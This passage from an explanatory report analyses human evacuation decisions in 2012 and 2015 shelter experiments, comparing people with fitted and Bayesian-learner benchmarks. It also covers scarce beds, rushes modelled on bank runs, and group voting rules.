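|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 27% |
| 1.0 | 88% | 100% |

The curves cross at a P of about 0.77. Below that, the policy fitted to people leaves slightly more readily than the best fixed policy, and above it slightly less. These differences add up over many steps. If P stays at 0.4 for 20 steps, the fitted policy has a 12% chance of having left, compared with 9% for the best fixed policy. The fitted curve also predicts fewer exits in the first ten steps than the researchers observed, so it makes people look closer to the best fixed policy than they were.

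### From a policy to a score

To score a policy, one needs the probability F that a person following it has left by the end of the trial. Schlesinger and colleagues let this probability grow at a rate equal to q times the chance that the person is still at home. If P is constant within each step, the solution is

F = 1 − e^(−S), where S is the sum of aP^b over all the steps.

In an invented trial, P is 0.4 for 20 steps, 0.6 for 10 and 0.8 for 5, and then the disaster strikes. For the best fixed policy, S = 20 × 0.0045 + 10 × 0.049 + 5 × 0.268 = 1.92, so F is 0.85. With the 2015 point values, the expected score is 4F after a strike, which is 3.4 points here, and 10 − 2F after a miss.

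The equation treats q as a continuous rate. Taken literally, it gives a policy with a = 1 a 63% probability of leaving within one step at P = 1, not the 100% in the table. At low likelihoods, the two readings give almost the same answer.

Schlesinger and colleagues added up the expected scores over the 48 distinct paths of P, for values of a from 0.5 to 1 and of b from 3 to 10. The best total was 300.27 points, compared with 342 for perfect hindsight. Many other policies with a between roughly 0.75 and 1 and b between roughly 4.5 and 7 came close. The point values and the numbers of strikes and misses imply that someone who left at the first moment of all 48 trials would have scored 292. The best policy therefore scored about 8 points more than one that ignores P.

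### How the learner updates

The learner begins with a uniform prior, so every combination of a and b in the same ranges is equally plausible. For its first trial it uses the average values, a = 0.75 and b = 6.5. After each trial it multiplies the weight on every policy by the chance that the policy would have been right in that trial, which is F after a strike and 1 − F after a miss. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and follows the policy with the highest weight in the next trial. It updates after all 16 practice trials and 128 main trials, but only the main trials count toward its score.

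The full calculation uses a grid of many policies, but three are enough to show how it works. Suppose the learner has only an eager policy (a = 1, b = 3), a middle one (a = 0.75, b = 6.5) and a reluctant one (a = 0.5, b = 10), and starts with equal weights. The first trial is the strike described above. In the second, P is 0.4 for 20 steps, 0.6 for 5 and 0.3 for 5, and then the disaster misses.

| | Eager | Middle | Reluctant |
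|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of being right in the strike | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Weight after the strike | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Chance of being right in the miss | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Weight after the miss | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Expected points over both trials | 12.2 | 12.5 | 11.0 |

After the strike, the eager policy's weight is 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.70 + 0.26) = 0.51. After the miss, its weight is 0.51 × 0.08 divided by the sum of the corresponding products for all three policies, which gives 0.09. Its weight drops from the highest of the three after one trial to the lowest after two because the eager policy would almost certainly have left before the miss.

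After all 144 trials, the learner's policy gave at most a 0.69 chance of leaving in one step. That chance is highest at P = 1, where it equals a, so the learner had settled on a = 0.69. Its expected score over the main trials was 802.9. On the sixteen individual trials with 50 beds, the only ones that match its assumptions, its expected score was 112 points, compared with 91 for the average participant.

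### Why the learner scores less than a fixed policy

The best fixed policy scored 812, about 9 points more than the learner. Schlesinger and colleagues attribute the gap to the fixed policy being "all-knowing", since they picked it with every trial in view, whereas the learner saw the trials one at a time. Such a gap is normal. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner that acts as well as possible on its beliefs typically does worse early on than a player who knows the conditions. For example, a racing driver has to drive and brake a few times to find out how slippery the track is.

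The published formulas suggest further explanations that the paper does not give. If the learner lacked only experience, its policy should have moved toward the best fixed policy as trials accumulated. Its a started at 0.75, at the edge of the range where scores are nearly optimal, and its b started well inside that range. By the end, a had fallen to 0.69, just outside the range and further from the best value of 1. The comparison is rough, because Schlesinger and colleagues calculated the range from the 48 distinct paths and the learner met many of them more than once. Even so, a moved in the wrong direction over 144 trials, which suggests that the learner was optimizing something other than points.

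The learner's update ignores the points, so if the penalty for a strike at home were 1,000 points instead of 10, the learner would go through the same sequence of policies. The update treats leaving before a miss and staying for a strike as equally bad, although the first wastes 2 points and the second wastes 4. In the example with three policies, the reluctant one ends up with three times the weight of the eager one despite earning 1.2 points less. Schlesinger and colleagues describe the learner as using the parameters with the "highest a posteriori expected value of reward", but their formula ranks policies by the probability that they would have been right.

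Multiplying these probabilities also penalises a policy heavily for a single trial in which it was nearly sure to be wrong. Suppose P stays at 0.9 for five steps and then drops sharply, and the disaster misses. With b = 5.90, the chance of still being at home after those five steps is 7% for a = 1 and 16% for a = 0.69. This trial therefore raises the learner's weight on a = 0.69 by a factor of 2.3 relative to a = 1, though their expected scores differ by only 0.18 points. False alarms like this would push the learner toward a low maximum chance of leaving, which may be why it ended at a = 0.69.

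Calling these weights probabilities has a more basic problem. Bayes' rule normally applies to hypotheses about the world that make the evidence more or less likely. "This threat moves quickly" is such a hypothesis, because it makes large jumps in P more likely, but a policy for leaving home has no effect on whether the disaster strikes. The update makes sense as imitation, where the learner acts as though it had watched someone who was right in every trial and estimates which a and b that person was using. But a person with perfect hindsight was not using any rule of this kind, so the estimate has no true a and b to converge on.

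A similar problem is known in reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn good actions from rewards. One popular approach adds an imaginary observation that an action was "optimal", then uses the rules of probability to infer what to do. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) argues that this approach ignores the learner's uncertainty about its environment and so can perform poorly even on simple tasks. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) adds that the approach's posteriors can be invalid and arbitrarily bad. The UCSB learner uses a different formula, but it also updates on an unobserved event, namely that a candidate policy had been right.

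One repair would be to use the points to update the weights. In generalised Bayesian inference, a method that *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) credits to Bissiri and colleagues, the learner multiplies each weight by e^(−ω × loss), where ω is a learning rate that sets how strongly each piece of evidence counts. With ω = 1 and the loss in points, the weights in the three-policy example become 0.37 for eager, 0.51 for middle and 0.12 for reluctant, the same order as their scores. If the weights start out equal, ω changes how far apart they are but not which policy leads. The leader is always the policy that would have earned the most so far, so this learner would end up with the best fixed policy for the trials it had seen.

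The learner's prior also gave it an advantage over participants. It ruled out any policy with more than a 6.4% chance of leaving in one step at P = 0.4, so the learner would seldom leave at low likelihoods even on its first trial. Participants probably also expected to leave more readily at high likelihoods than at low ones, but nobody told them how steep the difference should be. The learner's starting policy was already close to the best one, so learning could improve it only slightly.

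### Leaving in the safe window

Because the policies in the family don't depend on time, no choice of a and b makes a player wait until the window is about to close. The best fixed policy has a 9% chance of leaving during the 20 safe steps if P stays at 0.4 throughout, 28% if it stays at 0.5 and 62% if it stays at 0.6. Each of these exits gives up a free chance to see more news, by the argument about Ann and Bob.

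A small change would improve the policy. Whenever it calls for leaving in the safe window, the player would instead wait until step 18 and then leave, unless the screen shows two circles or fewer. With so few circles, P is below 0.3, so staying home to the end loses less on average than leaving. With a bed guaranteed, this version can't do worse on average than the original, and it does better whenever P could fall that low. It uses only information participants had on their screens.

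A participant can therefore exit early, as the "optimal" policy might have done in the same trial, and still be making a mistake. For the same reason, a person who waits until the safe window ends and then decides sensibly could beat the benchmark without better luck.

### A learner that also studies the threat

A fuller benchmark would learn about the threat instead of about policies. Crews treated as known the probabilities with which the situation changes from one moment to the next. A learner who doesn't know them can start with a prior over them, revise it as it watches, and plan under the uncertainty that remains. This is a Bayes-adaptive decision process. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) define the learner's situation as the current state of the world plus everything the learner has seen. The rules of this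 expanded problem are known, so working backwards from the end gives the best policy in principle.

The learning can be as simple as counting. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a version by Duff in which a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a set of running totals, represents the unknown probabilities. To estimate how often the number of circles changes from one step to the next, the learner starts with two imagined steps, one with a change and one without. After 100 real steps with 12 changes, it estimates the chance of a change as 13/102, or about 13%. Carlson and colleagues used the same arithmetic to estimate evacuation rates, while here it estimates how the storm changes.

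The learner's beliefs about the threat affect when it should leave. In the earlier example, with P = 0.4 and the safe window just closed, waiting was better only if h, the chance that the threat arrives before the next update, was below 50% for moves of 0.2 or 20% for moves of 0.1. If the learner thinks both sizes are equally likely, waiting loses 3.35 + 0.65h points on average and leaving loses 3.6, so the limit on h is 38%. The limit rises to 48% if earlier trials have made the learner 90% sure of the larger moves, and falls to 25% if it is 90% sure of the smaller ones.

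A Bayes-optimal planner also takes into account what it will learn. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes this as considering the effects of its own future changes in belief. Suppose h is 30% and the person is unsure how large the moves are but will find out just before having to choose. They will then wait if the moves are large, for an average loss of 3.44, and leave if they are small, for a loss of 3.60, giving an overall average of 3.52. A planner who assumed that its present uncertainty would last would expect to lose 3.545 by waiting, so it would overestimate its expected loss by 0.025 points.

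Calculating this exactly is usually impractical, because the number of possible beliefs is enormous or infinite. *EUBRL* (2025) describes a common shortcut, which is to plan with the belief held fixed, act, update the belief and plan again. This gives no value to actions whose only benefit is information, which is an important omission in many problems. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes methods that correct for this by adding to each action's expected reward an estimate of how much the resulting information would improve later choices.

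The evacuation task hardly needs that correction, because participants saw the rest of the trial and its outcome whether or not they had left. They never had to risk points to learn how the threat behaves. Since their actions in one trial don't affect what they know in the next, a Bayes-adaptive planner could solve each trial separately, starting from its beliefs at that point. The calculation would still be harder than the UCSB one, because the screen hid the threat's position and the planner would have to infer it. Schlesinger and colleagues did not attempt this calculation.

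In other tasks, people who leave stop getting evidence, and then perfect learning can look like a bias. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, analyses a person who must repeatedly choose between crossing grass that may hide a snake and taking a long detour. The person does not know how common snakes are and learns about them only by crossing. The best strategy is to cross until a bad encounter makes the detour the better choice, and then to take the detour forever, because it never brings evidence that could change the person's mind. If snakes are in fact rare, the person also overestimates the chance of a snake when they give up crossing. This reasoning would not justify a participant in the 2015 experiment becoming permanently cautious after a bad strike, since later trials would have kept supplying evidence.

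How well people compare with an ideal learner also depends on how much that learner has to find out. Acuña and Schrater (2010), in *Structure Learning in Human Sequential Decision-Making*, studied bandit problems, in which a person chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Studies of such tasks often find that people do worse than an ideal player who knows how the rewards arise. Acuña and Schrater instead used a Bayesian learner that was also unsure which of two reward structures it faced. This learner showed many of the habits that earlier studies had classed as errors, and people came close to its performance. Participants in the evacuation experiment may also have been unsure about structure. For example, they may have wondered whether a rising P tends to keep rising, and would have needed some trials to learn that it doesn't.

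A Bayes-adaptive benchmark would have its own difficulty, because its policy is optimal only relative to its prior. People who start out expecting violent storms should act differently in the first trials from people who expect slow ones, and neither group is making a mistake. The researcher has to choose a prior, and different priors would give different scores and, once the safe window has closed, different exit times.

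## Where did people depart from the optimal strategy?

Over the 128 usable trials of the 2015 experiment, the 50 participants scored 763 points on average, and the best scored 796. Schlesinger and colleagues calculated an expected score of 802.9 for their Bayesian learner. The average participant fell about 40 points short of that, or about 0.3 of the 10 points at stake on each trial, and the best participant fell about 7 points short.

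Some of that shortfall came from the limited number of beds and from group voting, not from poor judgement. The learner always finds a bed, but in a trial with 5 beds at least 45 of the 50 participants could not. If such a trial ended in a strike, the participants scored at most 0.4 points on average (five people with 4 points each), while somebody sure of a bed could score 4. Going by the mix of outcomes over the whole session, about seven of the fifteen individual trials with 5 beds ended in a strike, so the lack of beds in those trials could have lowered the average participant's score by up to 25 points. In the group trials, other people's votes also decided who went to the shelter.

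### A cleaner comparison that doesn't add up

The sixteen individual trials with 50 beds avoid both problems. In those trials the average participant scored 91 points, while the learner's expected score was 112, a shortfall of 1.3 points per trial. That is four times the shortfall per trial over the whole session, which is odd because the shortage of beds should have widened the gap in the other trials.

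Another published figure conflicts with an expected score of 112. Nguyen and colleagues give a success rate of 0.776 for individual trials with 50 beds, or about 12.4 good outcomes in sixteen trials. Under the 2015 point values, the only mix of outcomes that gives 91 points and 12.4 successes is ten strikes and six misses. Perfect hindsight would then score 10 × 4 + 6 × 10 = 100, so no learner could expect 112.

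Either one of the three figures is wrong, or they describe different sets of trials. If the success rate is right, the gap between people and the learner is less than 9 points, whichever score is wrong. If both scores are right, at least nine of the sixteen trials were misses, and someone who left immediately on every trial would have scored at least 100, which is 9 points more than the average participant. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain. The evidence for particular mistakes is stronger because it comes from when people clicked.

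### Leaving while waiting was free

In six of the 2012 runs, the students knew that the run would last exactly 60 seconds and that there was a bed for everybody, so it was best to decide at the last moment. In runs 2, 37 and 40, P never rose above 0.5 and the disaster missed, so people had little reason to leave. In runs 1, 3 and 4, Carlson and colleagues found that a significant number of people left well before the end, many of them after only about 30 seconds. Those who left that early decided without the last half minute of information, and in runs 3 and 4 this lost them points.

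In other runs, people came closer to the best timing. A single curve fitted to all the 2012 runs predicted too many exits before the 30-second mark and too few after it in nearly every run with an uncertain end. The disaster could not strike before that mark, so people were holding back while they were safe. In one run with 40 beds, more than half of the participants left at about 30 seconds.

The researchers then let the curve's maximum evacuation rate differ between periods. In runs with an uncertain end, it was 7% per second before the 30-second mark and 37% per second after it. In runs with a fixed end, it was 13% per second. In the uncertain runs, the maximum was about five times as high once the disaster could strike, but when there is a bed for everyone, the best rate before then is zero. With 50 beds, the curve reaches half its maximum when P is 0.7, which is 3.5% per second in the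 safe period. If P stayed at 0.7 for ten seconds of that period, about 30% of the people at home would leave. If P stayed at 0.5, about 3% would.

In the 2015 experiment, Schlesinger and colleagues saw some participants leave during the safe window in many trials, a few of them in the first half-second, even though P was fairly low and nobody was competing for beds. How often this happened is less clear. In the individual trials with 50 beds, the evacuation rate was zero or nearly zero at every displayed likelihood up to 0.4, but even a tiny rate can produce several exits when it applies to 50 people at every step. The researchers' fitted curve gives a rate of 0.6% per step at a likelihood of 0.4, so about 3 of 50 people would leave in the first ten steps of a trial that stayed at that level.

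The true number was higher on average, because the curve underestimated exits in the first ten steps and overestimated them between steps 10 and 35. Early exits therefore came mostly in a burst at the start, after which people still at home tended to wait. In trial 19, 34 of the 50 beds were still free at step 33, so the opening burst included at most 16 people. Everybody else went later in the trial, so the early leavers would probably have ended up in the same place anyway. Given what they knew at the time, leaving early was still a mistake.

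Nguyen and colleagues' histogram of when people decided to leave in all trials with 50 beds has two peaks of similar height, at step 4 and step 36. The early peak is a poor guide to how many people left early when they decided alone, because the histogram combines individual and group trials, and some group rules encouraged very early clicks. When one vote was enough to move the whole group, 29% of all decisions came at the first step, compared with 7% when the vote had to be unanimous and 8% when it took a majority.

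Early exits probably lowered scores only slightly. Someone who leaves at the start of a trial with P at 0.4 gives up at most 1.2 points on average, so if one person in ten did this in every trial, the group's average score would fall by at most 0.12 points per trial.

### Carrying over the last disaster

Participants also seemed to react to the previous trial. When P had shot up to 1 and caught many people at home, Schlesinger and colleagues noticed that a number of participants left very early in the next trial, whatever the likelihood or the number of beds. They also compared two trials in which groups of five left at the first vote. P followed very similar paths in both, but far more people left in one, and the researchers suggest the outcomes of the preceding trials may explain the difference.

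Other examples come from Nguyen and colleagues' neural network, which used P, the number of free beds and other conditions to estimate whether a given person would leave at each step. In trials 82 and 95, both individual trials with 25 beds, a few people left in the first steps although P was not changing. The network did not predict these exits, even though it took the number of beds into account. Trial 81 had ended with a strike, and the shelter had filled up in trial 94.

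In 2012, more people left early in runs 27 and 29 than Carlson and colleagues had predicted. Both runs had 10 beds for 50 people, and both came straight after runs in which many people had left too late to find a bed. The researchers offer these earlier runs as one explanation. People may also feel hurried before the 30-second mark when beds are very scarce, or the fitted curve may fail at such low bed counts. The data could not separate these possibilities.

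This reaction is a mistake because each disaster develops independently, so a strike in one trial does not make a strike in the next more likely. A participant could reasonably learn from a sudden jump that P can change quickly. During the safe window, however, that is a reason to wait, because P might also fall quickly.

The evidence for this pattern consists of examples. About 60 of the 128 trials in 2015 ended in a strike, so nearly half of all trials followed one, and a strike would often come just before an early burst even if strikes had no effect. A proper test would compare early exits after strikes with early exits after misses, in trials with the same number of beds and the same starting likelihood.

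### Following a rising likelihood

Nguyen and colleagues found that rapid increases in P led some people to leave even when P was below its average level at exit. When they gave their network the recent changes in P, the latest change in free beds and the shelter's total size, the share of decisions it predicted correctly rose from 78.0% to 80.2%. They added all of these at once, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the changes in P.

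The rise should have mattered very little, because the current P already reflects it. The rounding on the screen even gave people a slight reason to react in the opposite way, and to worry more at the same number of circles if P had been falling. If P moves in small steps and the display has just gone from four circles to five, the true value is probably only a little above 0.50. If it has just gone from six to five, the true value is probably close to 0.60.

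One good reason to pay attention to large changes in P after the safe window is that P usually swings more widely as the threat nears its target, so a big jump suggests that little time remains to decide. A sudden fall suggests the same thing, but the researchers report only that increases made people leave.

### Leaving late or never

Staying home at a high likelihood is a worse mistake than leaving early. Under the 2015 losses, staying to the end at a P of 0.8 adds 2.8 points to the average loss compared with leaving, more than twice the most that leaving early at a P of 0.4 can add.

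In the 2012 study, this mistake was typical of the lowest scorers. Carlson and colleagues estimated each participant's evacuation rate at each likelihood. The highest scorers' rates rose sharply from a likelihood of about 0.7, while the lowest scorers' rates stayed low and nearly flat. Across all 50 participants, total score correlated at 0.59 with the number of evacuations at 0.7 and at 0.39 with the total number of evacuations. The researchers suggest that high scorers may simply have reacted faster.

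Leaving often did not guarantee a good score. The participant with the fourth-lowest score left more often than anyone else, and much earlier, so many of those exits came before a miss. The correlations also depend on how many of the 47 runs ended in a strike, because leaving readily raises scores in a session with many strikes, even for people who judge the danger badly.

The pooled 2012 evacuation rate falls between a P of 0.8 and 0.9 because the people who leave quickly have mostly gone by then. This is a selection effect, not a further mistake. In an invented example, 44 people are at home when P reaches 0.8, of whom 24 are quick to leave and 20 are slow. P stays at 0.8 for three seconds, and in each second half of the remaining quick people and one slow person leave. At the end, 3 quick people and 17 slow people are still at home.

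The 24 exits came from 99 chances to leave (44, then 31, then 24), a rate of 24%. P then rises to 0.9 for one second, and 2 of the 3 remaining quick people and 2 of the 17 remaining slow people leave. That is 4 exits from 20 chances, so the pooled rate falls to 20% even though both groups became more likely to leave.

In the real data, some participants always left before P reached 0.9, so the rate at that level excludes them. The people who stayed too long at 0.9 were therefore a particular minority, and anyone who saw only the pooled curve would wrongly conclude that most people hesitate when the danger is greatest.

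### Were people consistent?

A person who leaves at a likelihood of 0.5 in one trial and 0.8 in another, under the same conditions, can't be choosing optimally both times unless the two choices are equally good. In 2012, the highest scorers left most consistently at 0.7, while the lowest scorers left at widely scattered likelihoods. In the 2015 data, however, Nguyen and colleagues found no significant correlation between participants' rank and how much their exits varied in either likelihood or time.

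One reason may be that rank in 2015 depended heavily on other people. Participants' total scores in the group trials formed two clusters of 25 people, with a gap between 385 and 397 points, and each cluster was one of the two large groups the researchers had assigned. Total scores in individual trials also did not correlate significantly with total scores in group trials. A participant's final rank was therefore a weak sign of how well that person decided alone.

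Scattered exits are also not always errors. The best moment to leave depends on the clock and the number of beds as well as on P, so even a perfect player would leave at different likelihoods in different trials. The 2012 participants seem to have taken these factors into account to some extent. Carlson and colleagues estimated a typical threshold of 0.72, somewhat above the 0.6 to 0.7 that is best for a player who considers only P, and most participants outscored that player.

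A fixed threshold describes people's decisions poorly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded in their later journal article that a model of individual behaviour should use a rate instead. With a rate, the same person in the same situation will sometimes leave and sometimes stay. This randomness cannot improve a person's expected score, because choosing randomly between two options is never better on average than always taking the better one.

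### What people learned during the session

In the 2012 experiment, some students left unnecessarily early in runs 1, 3 and 8. Carlson and colleagues found that people waited longer when the same paths of P came back in runs 35, 46 and 25. Runs 35 and 46 had too few beds for everyone, an uncertain end, or both. Either would be a reason to leave sooner, which makes the longer waiting more impressive.

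However, these are only three pairs from thirteen sets of repeated paths. In each pair, the first run stood out for its early exits, so some of the change may be unusual behaviour returning to normal.

To test whether people had also changed how they responded to the strike likelihood, the researchers compared evacuation rates in runs 1 to 8 with those in runs 37 to 40. They found no significant difference at high values of P and concluded that people had adapted to the time pressure but not to the likelihood. The comparison is weak because P never rose above 0.5 in runs 37 and 40, so only runs 38 and 39 could provide late evidence about high likelihoods. A modest change could easily have gone unnoticed.

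Experience seems to have made people leave sooner when beds were scarce. Schlesinger and colleagues report that in the 2015 individual trials with 25 beds, the shelter often still had free beds at step 20 early in the session. In each of the last four of these trials, it was full by step 10, even though P stayed at 0.5 or lower.

### Differences between people

Participants differed widely in when they left. In 2015, the participant who ranked 37th of 50 usually waited until P was at least 0.6 and the trial had reached step 30, while others often left near the start. Nguyen and colleagues added one number per participant to their network to represent general readiness to leave. This raised the share of correctly predicted decisions from 80.2% to 85.0%, more than any other addition to the model.

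Before the 2012 experiment, the students filled in questionnaires about their personality and their attitude to risk. The risk questionnaire covered six areas, including health and safety, gambling and investment, each on a scale from 1 (avoids risk) to 5 (seeks risk). Carlson and colleagues found that students who were more careful about health and safety tended to score higher in the experiment. The correlation between willingness to take health and safety risks and the experiment score was −0.31 (p = 0.02, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance 2% of the time if there were no real relation). Attitudes to financial risk had almost no relation to the experiment score (−0.04).

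The researchers then split the participants by how much their attitudes varied from one area to another. The correlation between willingness to take health and safety risks and the score was −0.50 among the 19 people whose attitudes varied a lot, and −0.18 among the other 31, which is weak enough to be chance. The researchers suggest that people whose attitude depends on the area may have adjusted better to the risks of the experiment. With groups this small, though, the difference between the two correlations could also easily be chance.

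People who were more willing to take investment risks also had higher thresholds for leaving (correlation 0.30, p = 0.03). The researchers advise caution because they tested nine correlations. They write of "Type II errors", which are failures to detect a real relation, but running many tests raises the risk of Type I errors, which are findings of relations that don't exist. If none of the nine relations were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a limit of about 0.006, and the result for investment risk does not meet it. The preprint's abstract mentioned the link between behaviour and risk attitudes, but Carlson and colleagues left it out of the journal version's abstract.

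## When is leaving early the right decision?

Leaving in the opening seconds of a trial is a mistake if everyone is guaranteed a shelter bed. If the shelter might fill up, leaving at once can be the better choice, because a person who waits for news risks having nowhere to go.

### How scarce beds have to be

The small example used for the optimal policy shows how large this risk has to be. P starts at 0.4 and ends at 0.8 a quarter of the time, at 0.4 half the time and at 0 a quarter of the time. A person who waits and then finds a bed loses 3.1 points on average. A person who finds the shelter full must stay home and loses 8, 4 or 0 points, or 4 on average. If r is the chance that a bed is still free at the last moment, the expected loss of waiting is

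3.1r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 0.9r.

Leaving at once loses 3.6 points, so waiting is better only if r is above 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

The formula assumes that the chance of the shelter filling doesn't depend on P. In practice, people leave when P climbs, so beds run out when they matter most. A bed saves 2.8 points if P ends at 0.8 but only 0.4 if P ends at 0.4. If the shelter always fills when P reaches 0.8 and never fills otherwise, a bed is free three quarters of the time, but waiting still loses 3.8 points, which is worse than leaving at once.

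If waiting means certainly missing out, the person has to leave now or never, so the one-off rule of leaving when P is above 1/3 applies. Carlson and colleagues reason similarly about the 2012 experiment. They expect a threshold just above 0.5 when beds are very scarce and the two possible mistakes are equally bad.

Even extreme scarcity doesn't justify leaving at every likelihood. In the 2015 individual trials with 5 beds, everyone who got away left with three or four circles showing. Three circles could mean a P of 0.30, where leaving loses 3.2 points on average and staying loses 3.0. Some of those exits may therefore have been mistakes, though very small ones.

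### What people did when beds were scarce

People left sooner when there were fewer beds. Nguyen and colleagues report that, in individual and group trials combined, people decided to leave on average at step 1.8 with 5 beds, step 17.3 with 25 and step 26.3 with 50.

In the fifteen individual trials with 5 beds, the beds were full by about step 3 or 4, although the disaster could not strike before step 20. They filled early partly because they went to the five fastest of 50 people, after which nobody else could leave. But if P had stayed at 0.4 and people had left at the rate fitted to the trials with ample beds, the fifth person would have left at around step 17. That rate understates how quickly people leave at the start, but probably not by enough to explain such a large difference.

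Behaviour was mixed when the shelter had 25 beds. Participants rushed to leave early in the last four of the thirteen individual trials, although Schlesinger and colleagues report that the shelter still had room at step 20 in all of the first nine. In two of those nine, where P stayed below 0.6, the shelter never filled. Across all trials with 25 beds, including group trials, decisions peaked at step 4 and again at step 24, just after the safe window closed.

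The 2012 participants adjusted less. In the fitted model, the evacuation rate reached half its maximum at a likelihood of 0.62 with 10 beds and 0.70 with 50. In one run with 40 beds and a fixed end, people waited for better information and then rushed to leave near the end, and some got stuck in transit. Waiting may still have been a good decision, because if all 50 had gone for the 40 beds at the last moment, each would have had an 80% chance of getting one.

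### When a rush justifies itself

A person's chance of finding a bed depends on what everybody else does. Suppose 50 people face the small example with 25 beds. If they all wait and then try to leave at once, each has a 50% chance of a bed and loses 3.55 points on average. Someone who left at the start would lose 3.6, so nobody gains by leaving early.

Suppose all 50 rush at the start. Half of them get a bed, and the average loss is 3.8 points. Anyone who held back would find the shelter full and lose 4, so nobody gains by waiting either. Economists call each of these patterns an equilibrium because no one can do better by changing only their own choice. Everyone does a quarter of a point worse on average in the rush, but anyone who expects it is right to join.

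A few people can tip the group from one pattern to the other. If five people leave at the start, the other 45 compete for 20 beds. Their chance of a bed is then 20/45, or 0.44, which makes waiting and leaving equally good. If a sixth person leaves, everyone else should go too. In trial 19 of the 2015 experiment, which had a bed for everybody, as many as 16 people may have left in the opening burst. A similar burst with 25 beds would make leaving early the right decision for all the others, even if the first people to go had no good reason to leave.

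Schlesinger and colleagues saw cascades in some trials, in which a few people leaving led to a large wave of exits. Participants also seem to have switched from waiting to rushing between the first nine trials with 25 beds and the last four. However, there were only four of these later trials, and they came at the end of the series, so other changes during the session could also explain the difference.

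With 5 beds, leaving first is better whatever people expect of each other. If all 50 wait, each has a 10% chance of a bed, and waiting loses 3.91 points, compared with 3.6 for leaving at once. Waiting would make sense only if no more than 11 people, including the one deciding, wanted a bed.

The best-known model of a self-fulfilling rush is about banks. A bank lends out most of its deposits for long periods and can't repay everybody at once, so a depositor who expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw first. Diamond and Dybvig, in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that ordinary deposit contracts have several equilibria, one of which is a bank run.

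Historical evidence suggests that such fears do most damage where there is a real weakness. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual US banks between 1863 and 1934. Runs hit both strong and weak banks. After a run, 59% of banks in the weakest tenth failed, while those in the strongest tenth seldom did. In 53 runs that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion, 11% of the banks failed, and these were weak or fraudulent. So depositors at sound banks usually had little need to join a run. A sound bank can borrow cash or suspend withdrawals for a while. But the shelter in the experiment couldn't add to its 25 beds, so latecomers did miss out.

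In a laboratory experiment on investment, people responded to rivals in much the same way. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, gave 72 students an opportunity whose value moved at random with an upward drift and could vanish at any moment. A student who seized it earned its value minus their own private cost, which was between 50 and 80 points. Students decided alone in some rounds and competed in groups of three in others, where only the first to act earned anything.

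Rivals make it best to act at a much lower value. For a student with a cost of 60, the optimal policy when alone was to wait until the value reached about 90 or 108, depending on how the value moved. With two rivals, the equilibrium was to act at about 67 or slightly below. The students also invested at lower values when they had rivals, at a median of 66 or 67 compared with 80 or 87 alone. The version published in 2010 reports the same effect.

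The students who competed also became quicker with practice. They first demanded a profit of about 7 to 8 points, then lowered it by 0.1 to 0.2 points per round over 25 rounds. Similarly, participants in the 2015 session filled the 25 beds sooner late in the session. In both cases, people who lost a race could see afterwards that others had moved first.

### Leaving as a group

In the group trials of the 2015 experiment, the voting rule determined which member's decision applied to the whole group. This was the first person to click under first-to-go and the last under last-to-go. Under majority vote, it was the third person to click in a group of 5 and the thirteenth in a group of 25.

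Under the first-to-go rule, one person's click commits the whole group to leaving, so larger groups are more likely to leave early. If one person in ten always leaves at the start, a randomly chosen group of 5 has a 41% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 25 has a 93% chance. Members should therefore be more patient than they would be alone, since somebody else will probably click if the danger becomes serious.

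There is little sign that people adjusted to the group rule. Under first-to-go, 29% of decisions came at step 1, against 7% under last-to-go, but this doesn't show that first-to-go made people hastier. If each of five members has a 7% chance of clicking at step 1, the chance that at least one of them does is 30%, so 29% is roughly what one would expect if people had ignored the rule. The 29% also includes trials with 5 and 25 beds, in which a quick exit could be right.

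In trial 38, a first-to-go trial with groups of 25, both groups had left by step 10, when P had risen only from 0.3 to 0.4, and the disaster missed. In trial 111, a last-to-go trial, both groups of 25 stayed until step 55. By then P had risen from 0.2 to 0.8, and the disaster struck shortly afterwards.

In trials with 50 beds, people clicked at a mean likelihood of 0.65 when alone, 0.62 in groups of 5 and 0.59 in groups of 25. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from these statistically significant differences that people use different strategies in groups. But under both majority vote and first-to-go, the recorded votes come disproportionately from the quickest members, which lowers the average even if nobody changes strategy.

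Schlesinger and colleagues tested for a change of strategy more directly. They simulated groups whose members left at the rates fitted to individual trials, applied the voting rules, and compared the results with real groups. In one first-to-go trial with groups of 5, real groups left far earlier than simulated ones, which the researchers interpreted as a change of strategy. The simulations were usually closer for groups of 25. However, the simulated members were all alike, while real groups contained a few people who habitually left early and who decide for the whole group under first-to-go. The fitted curve used in the simulations also predicts too few early exits even for people on their own.

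The evidence that people adjusted is stronger for the last-to-go rule. With 25 beds, several real groups voted unanimously to leave as P rose, in trials where the simulated groups often failed to agree. Members of the real groups must have voted to leave more readily than the individual curve predicts. Having fewer beds, knowing the rule or seeing other members' votes could each have caused this. The votes gave members no new information about the disaster, since everyone saw the same circles.

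### Did groups decide better?

Nguyen and colleagues give these success rates:

| | Alone | Groups of 5 | Groups of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials with 50 beds | 0.776 | 0.860 | 0.618 |
| Individual trials, any number of beds | 0.604 | | |
| First-to-go, any number of beds | | 0.655 | below 0.604 |
| Majority vote, any number of beds | | 0.607 | 0.75 |
| Last-to-go, any number of beds | | 0.608 | below 0.604 |

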